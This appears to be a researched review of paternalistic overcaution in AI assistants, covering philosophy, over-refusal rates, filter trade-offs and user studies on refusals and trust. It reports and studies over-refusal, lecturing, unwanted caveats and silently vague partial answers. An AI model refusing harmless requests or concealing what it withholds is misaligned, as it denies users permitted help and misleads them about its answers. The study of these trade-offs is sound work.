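# Trust and adoption costs of paternalistic AI behavior among expert and heavy users

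## What is paternalistic AI behavior, and who meets it most?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, write text and code, and carry out longer tasks. Their developers also train them to refuse some requests, because information that helps a pharmacist could also help someone poison a person. A *safeguard* is any training, filter or access rule that keeps a model from giving harmful help. When safeguards misfire, an assistant may decline a harmless request (*over-refusal*), add unwanted warnings, lecture the user, or hand the task to a weaker model. *Overcaution* covers all of these behaviors, whatever the motive.

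Overcaution is *paternalistic* when it limits, steers or corrects a competent user for the user's own supposed good, without the user having asked for that. Much overcaution has other purposes. For example, a filter against biological weapons may be triggered by a cancer researcher's question, but it isn't there to protect the researcher. The two kinds may look the same to her, but they have different reasons and need different remedies.

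### Dworkin's conditions and a nurse's question

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a widely used analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One person acts paternalistically towards another, by doing something or by omitting it, when three conditions hold:

1. The act or omission interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The other person has not consented to it.
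3. The only reason for it is a belief that it will make the other person better off, or otherwise serve their interests, values or good.

A nurse on a hospital ward has a patient who has lost count of his paracetamol tablets. She wants to know whether to worry, so she asks an AI assistant how much an adult can take before risking liver damage. The assistant declines to answer and suggests that she consult a healthcare professional.

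It is not obvious that this meets the first condition. Dworkin counts withholding information as a clear interference when the person has a right to it, as a patient has to a diagnosis. It is hard to argue that the nurse has a right to an answer from a commercial product, and she can find the figure in a reference book. Dworkin raises a similar case in which a father who doubts one child's ability to manage money leaves that child's share to a sibling, to spend in the child's interest. The child had no legal claim on the inheritance, so it is hard to say what liberty the father took away.

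The looser definition in the philosophy paper *Internal and External Paternalism* avoids the problem. It counts interference with a person's decision-making as well as limits on liberty, and requires only that the act ignore the person's values or preferences. The refusal qualifies under this definition because it replaces the nurse's view of what she can handle with someone else's. The definition also suits AI assistants better, because they can rarely forbid anyone anything and most of what users complain about is steering.

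The second condition is easy to meet because Dworkin reads it as requiring only the absence of consent. The person doesn't have to object, or even know that anyone is interfering.

### Whose safety is the refusal for?

Dworkin's third condition concerns motive, so whether the nurse's case meets it depends on why the developer trained the assistant to refuse. If the reason was that people who ask about overdoses may be planning to harm themselves, the refusal is for the asker's own good. If the reason was that the asker may poison somebody else, the refusal is meant to protect others and was wrongly applied to the nurse, but on Dworkin's analysis it is not paternalism.

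In practice, a developer sets one rule for everyone who sends a given kind of message. Most people who ask about paracetamol doses are well and mean no harm, but a few are in crisis. A rule that withholds the answer from those few also withholds it from a nurse who types the same words. Dworkin calls rules like this *impure* paternalism, because they restrict more people than they are meant to protect. In *pure* paternalism the two groups are the same, as when a beach bars swimmers while the lifeguards are away.

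A rule can also have more than one motive, and Dworkin wonders whether "only" is too strong a word for his third condition. One rough test is to ask how much of a rule the developer would keep if it no longer cared about the user's welfare. It would keep a filter against weapons work unchanged but drop the helpline number at the end of the nurse's answer.

Evidence of competence removes the reason for a rule that protects the user. A nurse, for example, can handle being told a toxic dose. But competence can increase the risk when the rule protects other people, since a trained virologist with bad intentions is more dangerous than an amateur. Evidence of identity and purpose would help in those cases, and it is the basis for *verified access*, which means looser safeguards for users who have supplied such evidence.

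Dworkin's distinction between soft and hard paternalism also applies to the nurse. He borrows John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist may stop him long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, but must then let him choose. An assistant that asks the nurse what the figure is for, and then answers, is close to soft paternalism. One that still refuses after she explains has moved to hard paternalism. It does have an excuse that Mill's bystander lacks, because nothing in the chat proves that she is a nurse.

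An assistant that gives no figure because it has no reliable one is not being paternalistic or applying a safeguard, since it isn't withholding anything. It abstains to avoid giving a wrong answer, whereas a refusal is meant to stop someone from misusing a right one. Developers measure the two separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers over-refusal in its chapter on safeguards and abstention on factual questions under honesty. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor on questions it had to answer from memory, and it gave both more right answers and more wrong ones.

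### Five kinds of reply

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, offer the most careful vocabulary for describing how assistants refuse. They draw on pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how people use language in context, and especially on its concept of *face*, the self-image a speaker wants others to respect. Any refusal threatens the requester's face. Their taxonomy has three layers. The first records whether the assistant complies fully, partially or not at all. The second records the reason given for non-compliance, which may be a claimed lack of capacity, the provider's policy, ethics, or no reason at all ("bare"). The third records the wording, including whether the refusal is explicit and which of eleven extra features accompany it, such as an apology, a hedge, a disapproving remark or an alternative.

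In a *flat refusal*, the assistant tells the nurse only that it cannot help with this request. This is bare, explicit non-compliance in the taxonomy.

*Lecturing* adds judgment, as when the AI tells her that information about overdoses is dangerous and that responsible people leave dosing to clinicians. Li and colleagues would code this reply as having an ethics-based reason, a negative stance and perhaps a "normative suggestion", meaning an alternative presented as morally better than what the user asked for. If the aim is to improve the user's character, this is what Dworkin calls moral paternalism.

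*Unsolicited caveats* leave the answer intact. The nurse gets her figure, along with a referral to a suicide helpline and a reminder that the assistant is no substitute for medical advice. Li and colleagues analyze wording only in refusals, so they count an answer with added caveats as full compliance. Dworkin reports that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein classes warnings and reminders as nudges, which push people towards a choice but leave every option open. That makes caveats the mildest form of overcaution in principle, though a heavy user may read the same one dozens of times a day.

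*Partial compliance* means answering in general terms while leaving out the details that could be misused. The nurse asked only for a number, but instead she reads that paracetamol damages the liver in large amounts and that prompt treatment matters, which she already knew.

In a *model downgrade*, the service passes a flagged request to an older or weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company launched its strongest public model in June 2026 with Claude Opus 4.8 answering queries on some topics instead. The nurse might well still get a correct answer, but a researcher with a harder question might get a worse one. A downgrade shows up in the taxonomy only if the weaker model also refuses.

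Fable 5's system card described interventions similar to the downgrade but less visible, which limit the model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models. Willison (2026), a software developer with a widely read blog, reported this under a heading warning that if Claude stops helping, "you'll never know". The interventions fully meet Dworkin's second condition, since the user is unaware of them. They don't meet the third, because the card justified them by the ability of recent models to speed up their own development, not by the user's welfare.

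Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and had GPT-5.5 label the 3,200 responses, after checking its labels against human ones. The models refused in 77% of cases. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave none, 6% cited policy and 1% claimed incapacity, so models that gave a reason nearly always objected to the request itself. About 55% of refusals offered some other kind of help, and 39% supplied it. Among the OpenAI and Anthropic models in the study, the share of refusals that included an apology fell from more than 90% in early 2024 to between 0 and 4% two years later.

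These prompts deserved caution, so the figures describe the style of refusals, not how often harmless requests are refused. The style probably carries over to harmless requests, because a model that mistakes one for a harmful request will tend to reply as if it were harmful. The nurse's question could easily be classed under suicide and self-harm, where around 40% of refusals still expressed disapproval. Li and colleagues also found replies to violent requests that recommended professional help in a way that implied the user was unwell.

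Researchers measure several parts of the nurse's response separately. *Trust* is her belief that the assistant is competent, honest and on her side. *Reliance* is what she does with its output: follow it, check it or ignore it. She may distrust an assistant and still follow it at three in the morning, when she has nobody else to ask. *Churn* is the share of users or subscribers who stop using a product in a given period. She adds to it only if she leaves altogether, but she might instead keep her subscription and take drug questions elsewhere. *Multi-homing* is using several assistants side by side and sending each task to the one that suits it. A company that tracks only cancellations will miss it. If the other assistant refuses fewer harmful requests than the first, it is a *less-safeguarded model*. *Displacement* is the movement of an activity from a restricted service to a less restricted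 one.

### Why harmless requests set off safeguards

Training is part of the cause. After a model has learned to predict text, developers shape its behavior in post-training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare candidate answers, and the model is rewarded for producing the kind they prefer. In Constitutional AI, a model working from written principles does part of that judging. If the dangerous examples are full of words like "kill" and "overdose", and a harmful answer is penalized more heavily than a needless refusal, the model can end up refusing harmless requests that contain those words. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a user asking a Llama 2 model how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. The model declines to explain how to harm any living being, "including a Python process". Developers can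 also vary the boundary from user to user. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes training the model to refuse a wider range of requests from people flagged as potentially high risk, so the same question may get an answer on one account and a refusal on another.

The other part is filters, which developers call classifiers. These are separate programs that score a request or reply for danger and intervene when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent questions. Because dangerous requests are rare, even an accurate filter blocks mostly harmless ones. Suppose 100 of a million requests are dangerous, and a filter catches 99 of them while wrongly blocking 0.2% of the rest. It blocks about 2,000 harmless requests along with the 99, so about 95% of its blocks are mistakes. Developers may accept that ratio when the potential harm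 is grave enough. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it wrote that it had tuned the filters conservatively to release the model both safely and quickly, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 because the model had become more capable in that area. By this reasoning, stronger models get more sensitive filters, at least until the filters improve.

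### How often it happens

Efforts to measure over-refusal go back to XSTest and OR-Bench, two sets of test prompts that look risky but are safe to answer. Al Hasan and Biswas used both in a May 2026 audit of 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The models refused between 0.04% (Mistral-7B) and 40.70% (Airavata, an Indian model) of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench. (The paper's text gives a minimum of 0.26%, but its full results include the lower figure.) Llama-3-8B refused 11.12%, while Qwen-2.5-7B, a model of similar size, refused 0.80%.

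Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that refusal habits are stable within a model family and that post-training drives them more than architecture does. The second conclusion is easier to accept than the first. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 3.67% of the same prompts, a third of the rate of the Llama-3-8B model it replaced. Such a steep drop between closely related models suggests a change in training, but it also shows that refusal habits were not very stable within that family. A more robust finding is that over-refusal had almost no correlation with harmful compliance across the models (r = −0.03), so models that refused more harmless prompts were not reliably safer. Qwen-2.5-7B had low rates of both, while Airavata refused two in five harmless prompts and still complied with 11.70% of harmful ones.

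These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the rates depend heavily on the prompts. Airavata, whose rate on OR-Bench was 40.70%, refused only 1.56% of the safe prompts in XSTest.

System cards are a better guide to current commercial models. Anthropic tests its models on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, across 16 policy areas and seven languages. It runs the tests once through the programming interface (API), without added instructions, and once with the instructions that it puts before every conversation on claude.ai, its consumer product.

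| Model | Over-refusal, bare model | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.03% | not available there |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |

The standing instructions raise over-refusal for every model measured both with and without them. They also raised Fable 5.1's rate of harmless responses to harmful requests from 94.67% to 99.53%. Average rates can hide higher over-refusal on particular kinds of tasks. Anthropic found that on coding tasks related to cybersecurity, Sonnet 5 over-refused more than the older Sonnet 4.6 but refused malicious requests much more reliably.

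The low over-refusal rates in the table, including 0.01% for Fable 5, come from tests that Anthropic ran without the filters that surround the models in production. In some fields, those filters do most of the blocking. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the filters triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, a figure that includes requests they were right to catch. Outside tests of Fable 5 showed that blocking varied widely by field. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback to the weaker model on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

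Two months later, in August, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% but still barred dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). (*Dual-use* knowledge serves both legitimate and harmful ends. A question about overdose thresholds is a borderline case.) Fable 5.1, released in September, lets every user look for vulnerabilities in source code. Its cybersecurity filters make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more readily than Opus 5's. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public still had strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards in November, and organizations still had to apply for the less restricted Mythos.

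### What the rates mean for heavy users and experts

An assistant that blocks a fraction of a percent of harmless requests may seem fine to occasional users but constantly irritate *heavy users*, who turn to assistants many times a day. If it blocks a share *p* of harmless requests and each block is independent of the others, the chance of at least one block in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.2%, someone who makes 5 requests a week has a 1% chance of a block that week and can expect one about every two years. Someone who makes 500 requests a week has a 63% chance and can expect one block a week.

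An *expert user* is someone with professional knowledge of the subject of the request. Safeguards concentrate on particular subjects, and some experts work on those subjects every day. If a service blocks 5% of harmless requests in a toxicologist's field, a toxicologist who makes 100 such requests will have five blocked on average, and has a 99.4% chance of at least one block. The chance of at least one block reaches 50% after 14 requests, compared with 347 at the general rate of 0.2%. For biologists and security researchers who used Fable 5 in its first weeks, the rate may well have been higher than 5%.

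The assumption that blocks are independent is wrong, which makes averages misleading. A filter that blocks one question about viral proteins will probably block the next. Suppose all the blocks fall on one user in ten, who has 2% of requests blocked. The service-wide average is still 0.2%, but users in that tenth who make 500 requests a week hit about ten blocks a week on average. A developer who looks only at the average cannot tell this situation from one where all users share the blocks equally.

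Experts and heavy users are different groups, though studies often merge them under labels such as "professionals" or "power users". A toxicologist may consult an assistant three times a month, while a student who uses one for every assignment may not yet be an expert in anything. The toxicologist is far more likely to have any given request blocked, and she knows enough to recognize when a block was a mistake or a partial answer left out the part that mattered. The student uses the assistant often enough to notice when its behavior changes from month to month, and has more reason to keep a second one open. A programmer who tests systems for security flaws all day belongs to both groups, because each request is more likely to be blocked and there are many of them. Researchers who recruit mainly people like that cannot tell whether their irritation comes from the subject or from the number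 of requests.

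## What do experiments show about refusals, lecturing and trust?

Experiments agree that people dislike it when an AI assistant refuses a request, and that the wording of the refusal affects how much they dislike it. There is much less evidence on whether refusals reduce trust. Most of the people tested were paid members of online survey panels, not experts.

### Votes in Chatbot Arena

The most natural data come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, read replies from two AI models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analyzed 49,938 of these contests. Pasch labeled 3,500 replies by hand, trained a small language model on most of them, and used it to classify all the replies. The model's labels matched his on 88% of the hand-labeled replies held back from training.

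Pasch calls a refusal *ethical* if the model declines for legal, moral or safety reasons, and *technical* if it declines because of a limitation, such as having no access to today's gold price. A *disclaimer* raises an ethical concern but still attempts the task. For example, one reply opened with a statement against gambling and then gave the betting formulas the user wanted.

| Type of reply | Share of all replies | Win rate | Win rate against an ordinary answer |
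|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | n/a |
| Ethical disclaimer, then an answer | 1.2% | 38% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer, then an answer | 5.7% | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 4% |

Ordinary answers win only 36% of the time because so many contests end in ties. The 38% for ethical disclaimers overstates how well they do, since some of those replies competed against an outright refusal. After Pasch adjusted for the competing models, reply length and how closely the replies matched the prompt, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21. An ethical disclaimer lowered it by 7 points, about a fifth as much as an ethical refusal.

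Voters punish ethical refusals more than technical ones. Pasch suggests that ethical refusals come across as moralizing or patronizing, while technical ones sound like honest limitations. That may be right, but voters don't give reasons, and the two kinds of refusal respond to different kinds of prompts. If someone asks for the current gold price and one model refuses because it can't look it up, the other model's "ordinary answer" may be an invented number. Some voters will notice and rightly prefer the refusal, which would produce a gap even if nobody felt patronized.

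Many of the ethical refusals were probably mistakes. When Pasch ran the prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags harmful text, it flagged only 30% of those that models had refused on ethical grounds. The rest included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won slightly more often on flagged prompts, 11% against 7%. But even when the tool flagged a prompt as seeking help with something illicit, voters preferred the refusal only 15% of the time and the other model's response 34% of the time.

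The great strength of these data is that voters wrote their own prompts and presumably wanted an answer to many of them. But people who compare chatbots for a public ranking are not typical users, and some were surely testing what the models would refuse.

### Assigned motives

The votes don't show why people wanted an answer. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by assigning motives. They recruited 480 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and gave them questions that look harmless but could serve a bad purpose. For a question about how to make fire without matches, some participants had to imagine that they were preparing for a camping trip, and others that they wanted to burn evidence of a crime.

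GPT-4o wrote five replies to each question in advance:

- Full compliance answers the question.
- A flat refusal declines without elaborating.
- An explained refusal declines and gives a reason.
- A redirection declines but offers related information.
- Partial compliance gives only general information and never mentions that it is holding anything back.

Each participant rated eight exchanges on seven-point scales, giving 3,840 ratings of each kind. For half of the participants, the assistant worked as intended, answering when the motive was innocent and holding back when it was malicious. For the other half it did the reverse, so it refused the camper's innocent request and helped the arsonist.

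The approximate averages below follow from the paper's regression coefficients. All columns except the second are for people with innocent motives.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Satisfaction, malicious motive | Frustration | Transparency | Willingness to use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.7 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
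| Explained refusal | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Flat refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

A flat refusal lowered innocent users' satisfaction from near the top of the scale to near the bottom. With partial compliance, the negative effects on satisfaction, frustration and willingness to use the chatbot again were about 60% smaller than with a flat refusal. Explaining the refusal or redirecting the user also helped, but much less.

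Zheng and colleagues conclude that the user's motive hardly matters. For instance, when participants rated whether a reply was ethically appropriate, the type of reply explained 22% of the variation in their ratings and the motive explained 0.04%. This comparison is less striking than it looks, because a bad motive should make refusals look better and compliance look worse, and those two effects cancel out in an average. A fairer test is whether participants gave lower ratings when the reply was wrong for the motive. They did, but only by 0.38 points, and the mismatch explained 1.3% of the variation, still far less than the type of reply.

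On average, users with innocent motives rated flat refusals about 0.7 points lower than users with malicious motives did, and there was practically no difference for partial compliance. The paper also reports that malicious users reacted worse to refusals than innocent ones, but its regression can't support that claim. The regression includes the motive, the type of reply and whether there is a mismatch, and it lets the effect of a refusal vary with the motive. In this experiment, the motive and the type of reply together determine whether there is a mismatch, so the regression can't separate the effects of the three. The group averages don't have this problem.

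### Why user preference can't set the level of caution

People playing malicious parts were also much more satisfied when the assistant helped them, rating full compliance 5.4 and a flat refusal 2.4. They rated full compliance as more ethically appropriate too, at about 5.8 compared with about 4.1 for a flat refusal. Together with the Arena votes on illicit prompts, this means that a developer who only minimized user dissatisfaction would remove refusals that protect other people.

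The ethics ratings can be read more charitably. The questions were mild, such as what documents people need to prove their identity, and anyone can look up the answers, so participants may have thought that refusing would protect nobody. They were also only pretending to be criminals, and Zheng and colleagues could not check how seriously they took the part. Even so, satisfaction is a poor guide to how cautious an assistant should be, because a bad answer usually harms someone other than the user, and that person isn't surveyed.

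This limits what the experiments can contribute to a debate about overcaution. They can measure how much a refusal lowers satisfaction or stated willingness to return, but they can't show whether a particular refusal is worth that loss.

### Does softer wording help?

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies on the wording of refusals, one using requests that a model lacks the ability to fulfill and the other using requests that policy forbids. Both compared a brief denial that gave no reason with factual, diverting and opinionated styles. Participants found the brief denial the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting style, which steers the user towards something else.

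Zheng and colleagues borrowed three of their reply types from that work and added partial compliance. In their study, innocent users were only slightly more satisfied with redirections than with explained refusals (2.7 against 2.5), so the case for redirecting people looks weaker than it did in 2024. A bare "no" was the worst option in both studies. In Pasch's data, too, ethical refusals won more often when they were longer or stayed closer to the user's prompt, though length didn't significantly help technical refusals.

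Partial compliance clearly does best among the alternatives to a full answer, but there are two reasons to doubt that it would do as well with experts.

One is the choice of questions, which included "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the benefits of a balanced diet?" A general answer gives most people nearly everything they wanted from these. The nurse with the paracetamol question needs a number, so she would probably rate a general reply much closer to a refusal.

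The other is honesty. Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague. Participants with innocent motives rated it more transparent than a refusal that openly gave its reasons (4.5 versus 3.9). They had no easy way to notice what was missing. An expert can often notice, and may conclude that the assistant is either ignorant or hiding something. A user who discovers the omission later might lose more trust than if the assistant had openly refused, but none of these experiments tested that. A reply that gave the same general information and admitted to leaving out details might avoid the problem, but Zheng and colleagues didn't include one.

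Developers' training methods may also discourage partial compliance. Zheng and colleagues scored the replies with five reward models, which learn to predict human preferences and help to steer post-training, and with GPT-4o. These automatic judges often ranked partial compliance last, although people preferred it to every kind of refusal. The nine language models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, seldom used it. Those models are now old, so these results are better evidence about the training signal of the time than about current assistants.

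### How often an explanation helps

Most of this research covers a single exchange, but heavy users meet refusals repeatedly. Tang and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about mental health support in *Beyond the Single Turn*, treating a refusal as one part of a longer interaction. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) test the effect of refusal frequency in an experiment in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*.

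In one experiment, 599 Americans on Prolific each saw 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, with replies prepared in advance. Some answers were true and some were false. Depending on their group, participants saw no refusals, two or four among the 18 replies. In a refusal, the AI either stated only that it was unable to answer or added that it had found too little information or conflicting information. Participants rated each reply on a five-point scale.

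Satisfaction with refusals that came without an explanation was close to the minimum, at 1.23 when refusals were rare and 1.24 when they were frequent. Adding an explanation raised it to 1.91 when refusals were rare but only to 1.41 when they were frequent, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. The difference between the two gains was significant, so explanations seemed to work less well on people who met more refusals.

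Even Nahar's low-refusal group got two refusals in 18, or 11%. Anthropic's own tests of its recent models put over-refusal at a fraction of a percent, so most people today probably meet refusals much less often than that, and an explanation might help them at least as much as it helped the low-refusal group. The biologists who used Fable 5 in its first weeks were more like the high-refusal group, or worse off. If the pattern carries over, a better explanation would have done little to placate them.

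But the pattern may not carry over, because Nahar and colleagues studied abstaining, where the assistant refuses because it lacks knowledge. That reason casts no doubt on the user. Telling a toxicologist that her question is too dangerous to answer is different, and the votes in Pasch's study suggest that people take it worse.

### Satisfaction and trust come apart

In Nahar's experiment, people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than true ones. On the five-point satisfaction scale, true answers scored roughly 3.8, false answers 3.0, and bare refusals 1.2.

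This doesn't show that people, on reflection, prefer false answers to no answer. Nobody in the study had to act on an answer, so a wrong one had no consequences for them and at least gave them something to read. Participants were also asked how satisfied they were with "the AI's answer", and it is hard to be satisfied with an answer you didn't get.

At the end, participants rated the whole system on 13 items, including whether it was trustworthy, reliable and competent, and whether they intended to use it again. The five groups gave practically the same ratings (p = 0.70). People who had met four refusals in 18 questions thought no worse of the AI overall than people who had met none, even though they had strongly disliked each refusal. Nahar and colleagues point to earlier research in which people found systems that withheld uncertain predictions just as competent and trustworthy as systems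 that always made a prediction.

This null result doesn't rule out a real effect. With about 120 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of a third of a point between two groups, but could easily have missed a smaller one. A bigger problem is that between 39% and 50% of the replies in every group were false, so all the participants were evaluating a rather bad assistant. A few refusals may not have made much difference to an opinion that was already lukewarm (3.28 out of 5 on average). Nahar and colleagues also averaged all 13 items into one score because the items were correlated, which would make a fall in trust alone harder to see.

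Refusals didn't build trust either. Participants rated answers from systems that sometimes admitted ignorance as no more accurate than answers from the system that never refused.

Nahar and colleagues found one exception to the null result. Participants who scored high on *need for cognitive closure*, a dislike of uncertainty and of questions with many possible answers, rated the system that never refused 0.41 points above the others. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. The users who most want an assistant to stop refusing may therefore be the most easily misled by a confident wrong answer.

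Refusals did a lot of damage in Chatbot Arena but little to overall opinion in Nahar's study. The studies differ in many ways, but part of the reason may be that Arena voters see another model's reply on the same screen, while Nahar's participants saw only one system. If so, people who use several assistants side by side should judge refusals more harshly than people who use only one. None of these studies tested this directly.

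Zheng and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to continue using the chatbot, but did not ask about trust. The reported likelihood fell steeply after a refusal. This is weak evidence about whether people really leave, because participants answered seconds after a frustrating reply and none of them depended on the chatbot.

### Lecturing and psychological reactance

Paternalistic behavior can annoy even people who get help, because they don't like being told what to do. Psychologists explain this with Jack Brehm's theory of *psychological reactance*. When people feel that something threatens their freedom to choose, they want to win it back, often by doing exactly what they were discouraged from doing.

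The threat can be indirect, and people may not have cared about the option before. *Don't touch that dial*, a paper on smart thermostats, gives the example of someone looking forward to a quiet evening at home until a sibling asks to borrow the family car. Going for a drive then seems appealing. According to the paper, people can also react this way to messages meant to benefit them. Paternalism is always meant to benefit the people it affects.

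Some people are more prone to reactance than others. According to the review *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, psychologists measure this tendency with statements such as "regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me", and younger people tend to show more of it. In *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, Petrova (2026) describes a research synthesis in which forceful language made people feel their freedom was threatened and made them less likely to be persuaded.

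Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, tested this with a chatbot. They asked 158 Americans from Prolific to imagine themselves in two situations. In one, they have high blood pressure and have resolved to eat better, but now intend to order a large fast-food meal. Participants told the chatbot about this plan, and it tried to correct them. It told one group directly, "You should not eat a large pizza with extra cheese." With another group it was polite, saying that it respected their choice and asking whether they had considered a salad. With a third, it seemed to let its disapproval slip and then backtracked.

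Participants rated the direct bot 2.75 on a scale of threat to freedom, which covered whether the message had tried to pressure or manipulate them. They rated the polite bot 2.00, a medium to large difference (0.77 standard deviations). The direct bot also made them angrier (2.45 against 1.73). The bot that let its disapproval slip did no better than the direct one on either measure, although people found it more surprising. Participants also found the direct message less persuasive than the polite one (2.62 against 3.44). On this evidence, lecturing makes the users who most need advice less inclined to take it.

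These effects should not be exaggerated, since even the people who got a blunt order were mostly not angry on the 1-to-7 scales. Participants also described the polite bot's messages as boring. And the scenario isn't purely paternalistic, because the imaginary patient has already decided to eat better, so the chatbot is partly holding him to his own plan.

Half of the situations concerned the user's own diet, sleep or money, and the other half concerned society, such as saving water or flying less. The personal advice did not provoke more reactance, which suggests that people weren't objecting specifically to being protected from themselves. People felt their freedom was threatened about equally in both, and the direct bot's messages caused slightly more anger when they were about society, though this difference was only borderline significant. So the distinction between paternalism and protecting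 others, which is important for deciding what a developer may justifiably do, may not matter much to the user. However, using a hosepipe harms others in a much weaker sense than releasing a virus does, and people may be more forgiving of a restriction when they can see that the danger is serious.

An earlier experiment, *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions*, suggests that explaining an AI system to people may not reduce their reactance. The experimenters varied whether people knew that they were dealing with AI and whether they got an explanation of it. Neither made a measurable difference to reactance. The AI's task mattered more. People resisted social media filters more than average and navigation advice less. This fits the fact that filters hide things from people, whereas navigation systems suggest routes that people can ignore.

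None of these studies measured reactance to a refusal. A refusal restricts the user more than a correction does, so it might cause a stronger reaction, but that reaction would include frustration at not getting an answer. An experimenter could separate reactance from this frustration by comparing an ethical refusal with a technical one for the same question, since both leave the user without an answer but only the ethical refusal implies a judgment about the request. The studies also didn't ask participants directly whether they felt that the assistant was talking down to them, even though the word "patronizing" often comes up in discussions of the results.

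### Would experts react differently?

None of these studies compares experts with novices, and there appears to be no published experiment on AI refusals that does. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yoonsu Kim and others on how users' knowledge affects their dissatisfaction with ChatGPT, but it covered unsatisfactory answers in general rather than refusals specifically.

Many of the participants in Nahar and colleagues' study were close to being heavy users of AI. About 36% used AI tools daily or almost daily, and 39% rated their own expertise in AI as advanced. But the researchers used these answers only to balance the groups, and expertise in AI doesn't imply knowledge of toxicology.

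Experts may react more strongly than the panelists to some kinds of overcaution. The panelists had no work waiting, so a refusal only irritated them for a moment. A nurse on a ward loses time, and she knows that her question was reasonable. She can also judge the explanation she gets. Being told that information is dangerous when it is printed in every pharmacology textbook could annoy her more than a refusal with no explanation.

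Experts may object more than other users when an assistant withholds a correct answer, but less when it says it doesn't know. Nahar's participants could only partly tell which answers were false, which may be one reason they preferred false answers to refusals. A specialist who immediately spots a false answer has no use for it and knows it could mislead someone less informed, so she might prefer the assistant to admit that it doesn't know.

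## What do users say about being managed by an assistant?

Interviews and surveys, unlike most of the experiments, reach people who ran into an assistant's caution while trying to get something done. In the largest such study, about 12% of users complained that AI is too restricted, without being asked about restrictions. More than twice as many complained that it is unreliable.

### How many users complain of overrestriction

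Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a claude.ai account to an interview about their hopes and fears for AI. A version of Claude asked a fixed list of questions and made up follow-ups as it went. It interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages. Anthropic published the results in March 2026 in *What 81,000 people want from AI*.

To draw out concerns, the interviewer asked whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". Claude sorted the answers into categories. An interview could fall into more than one category, and people raised 2.3 concerns on average.

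| Concern | Share of interviews | What the category covers |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliability | 26.7% | Invented facts, fake citations, time lost to checking |
| Jobs and the economy | 22.3% | Unemployment, inequality, stagnant wages |
| Autonomy and agency | 21.9% | AI deciding without oversight, people becoming passive |
| Overrestriction | 11.7% | Excessive safety measures, paternalistic filtering, blocked legitimate uses |
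| Sycophancy | 10.8% | AI that agrees too readily and encourages delusions |

Overrestriction came tenth of 13 main concerns. The question was about how AI might develop, so the 11.7% figure is not the share of users who have met a refusal. People could raise this concern without ever having been refused, and people who are refused every week might raise another one, such as jobs. For some other concerns, Anthropic separated experience from expectation. For example, 46% of the people who feared that AI erodes thinking skills had seen it happen. The article makes no such split for overrestriction.

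The category also mixes restrictions that protect the user with restrictions that protect others. It would include both a biologist blocked by a weapons filter and a tired parent sent to a helpline. An assistant can steer people without refusing anything, and some complaints about this probably ended up in the autonomy category. A Japanese student in that category said "it feels like Claude is drawing the line", and added that even this remark didn't feel like the student's own opinion.

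With so many interviews, random sampling error is only about 0.2 percentage points, but errors in the coding could be much larger. If Claude wrongly applied the overrestriction label to 3% of all interviews, those mistakes would make up a quarter of the interviews with that label.

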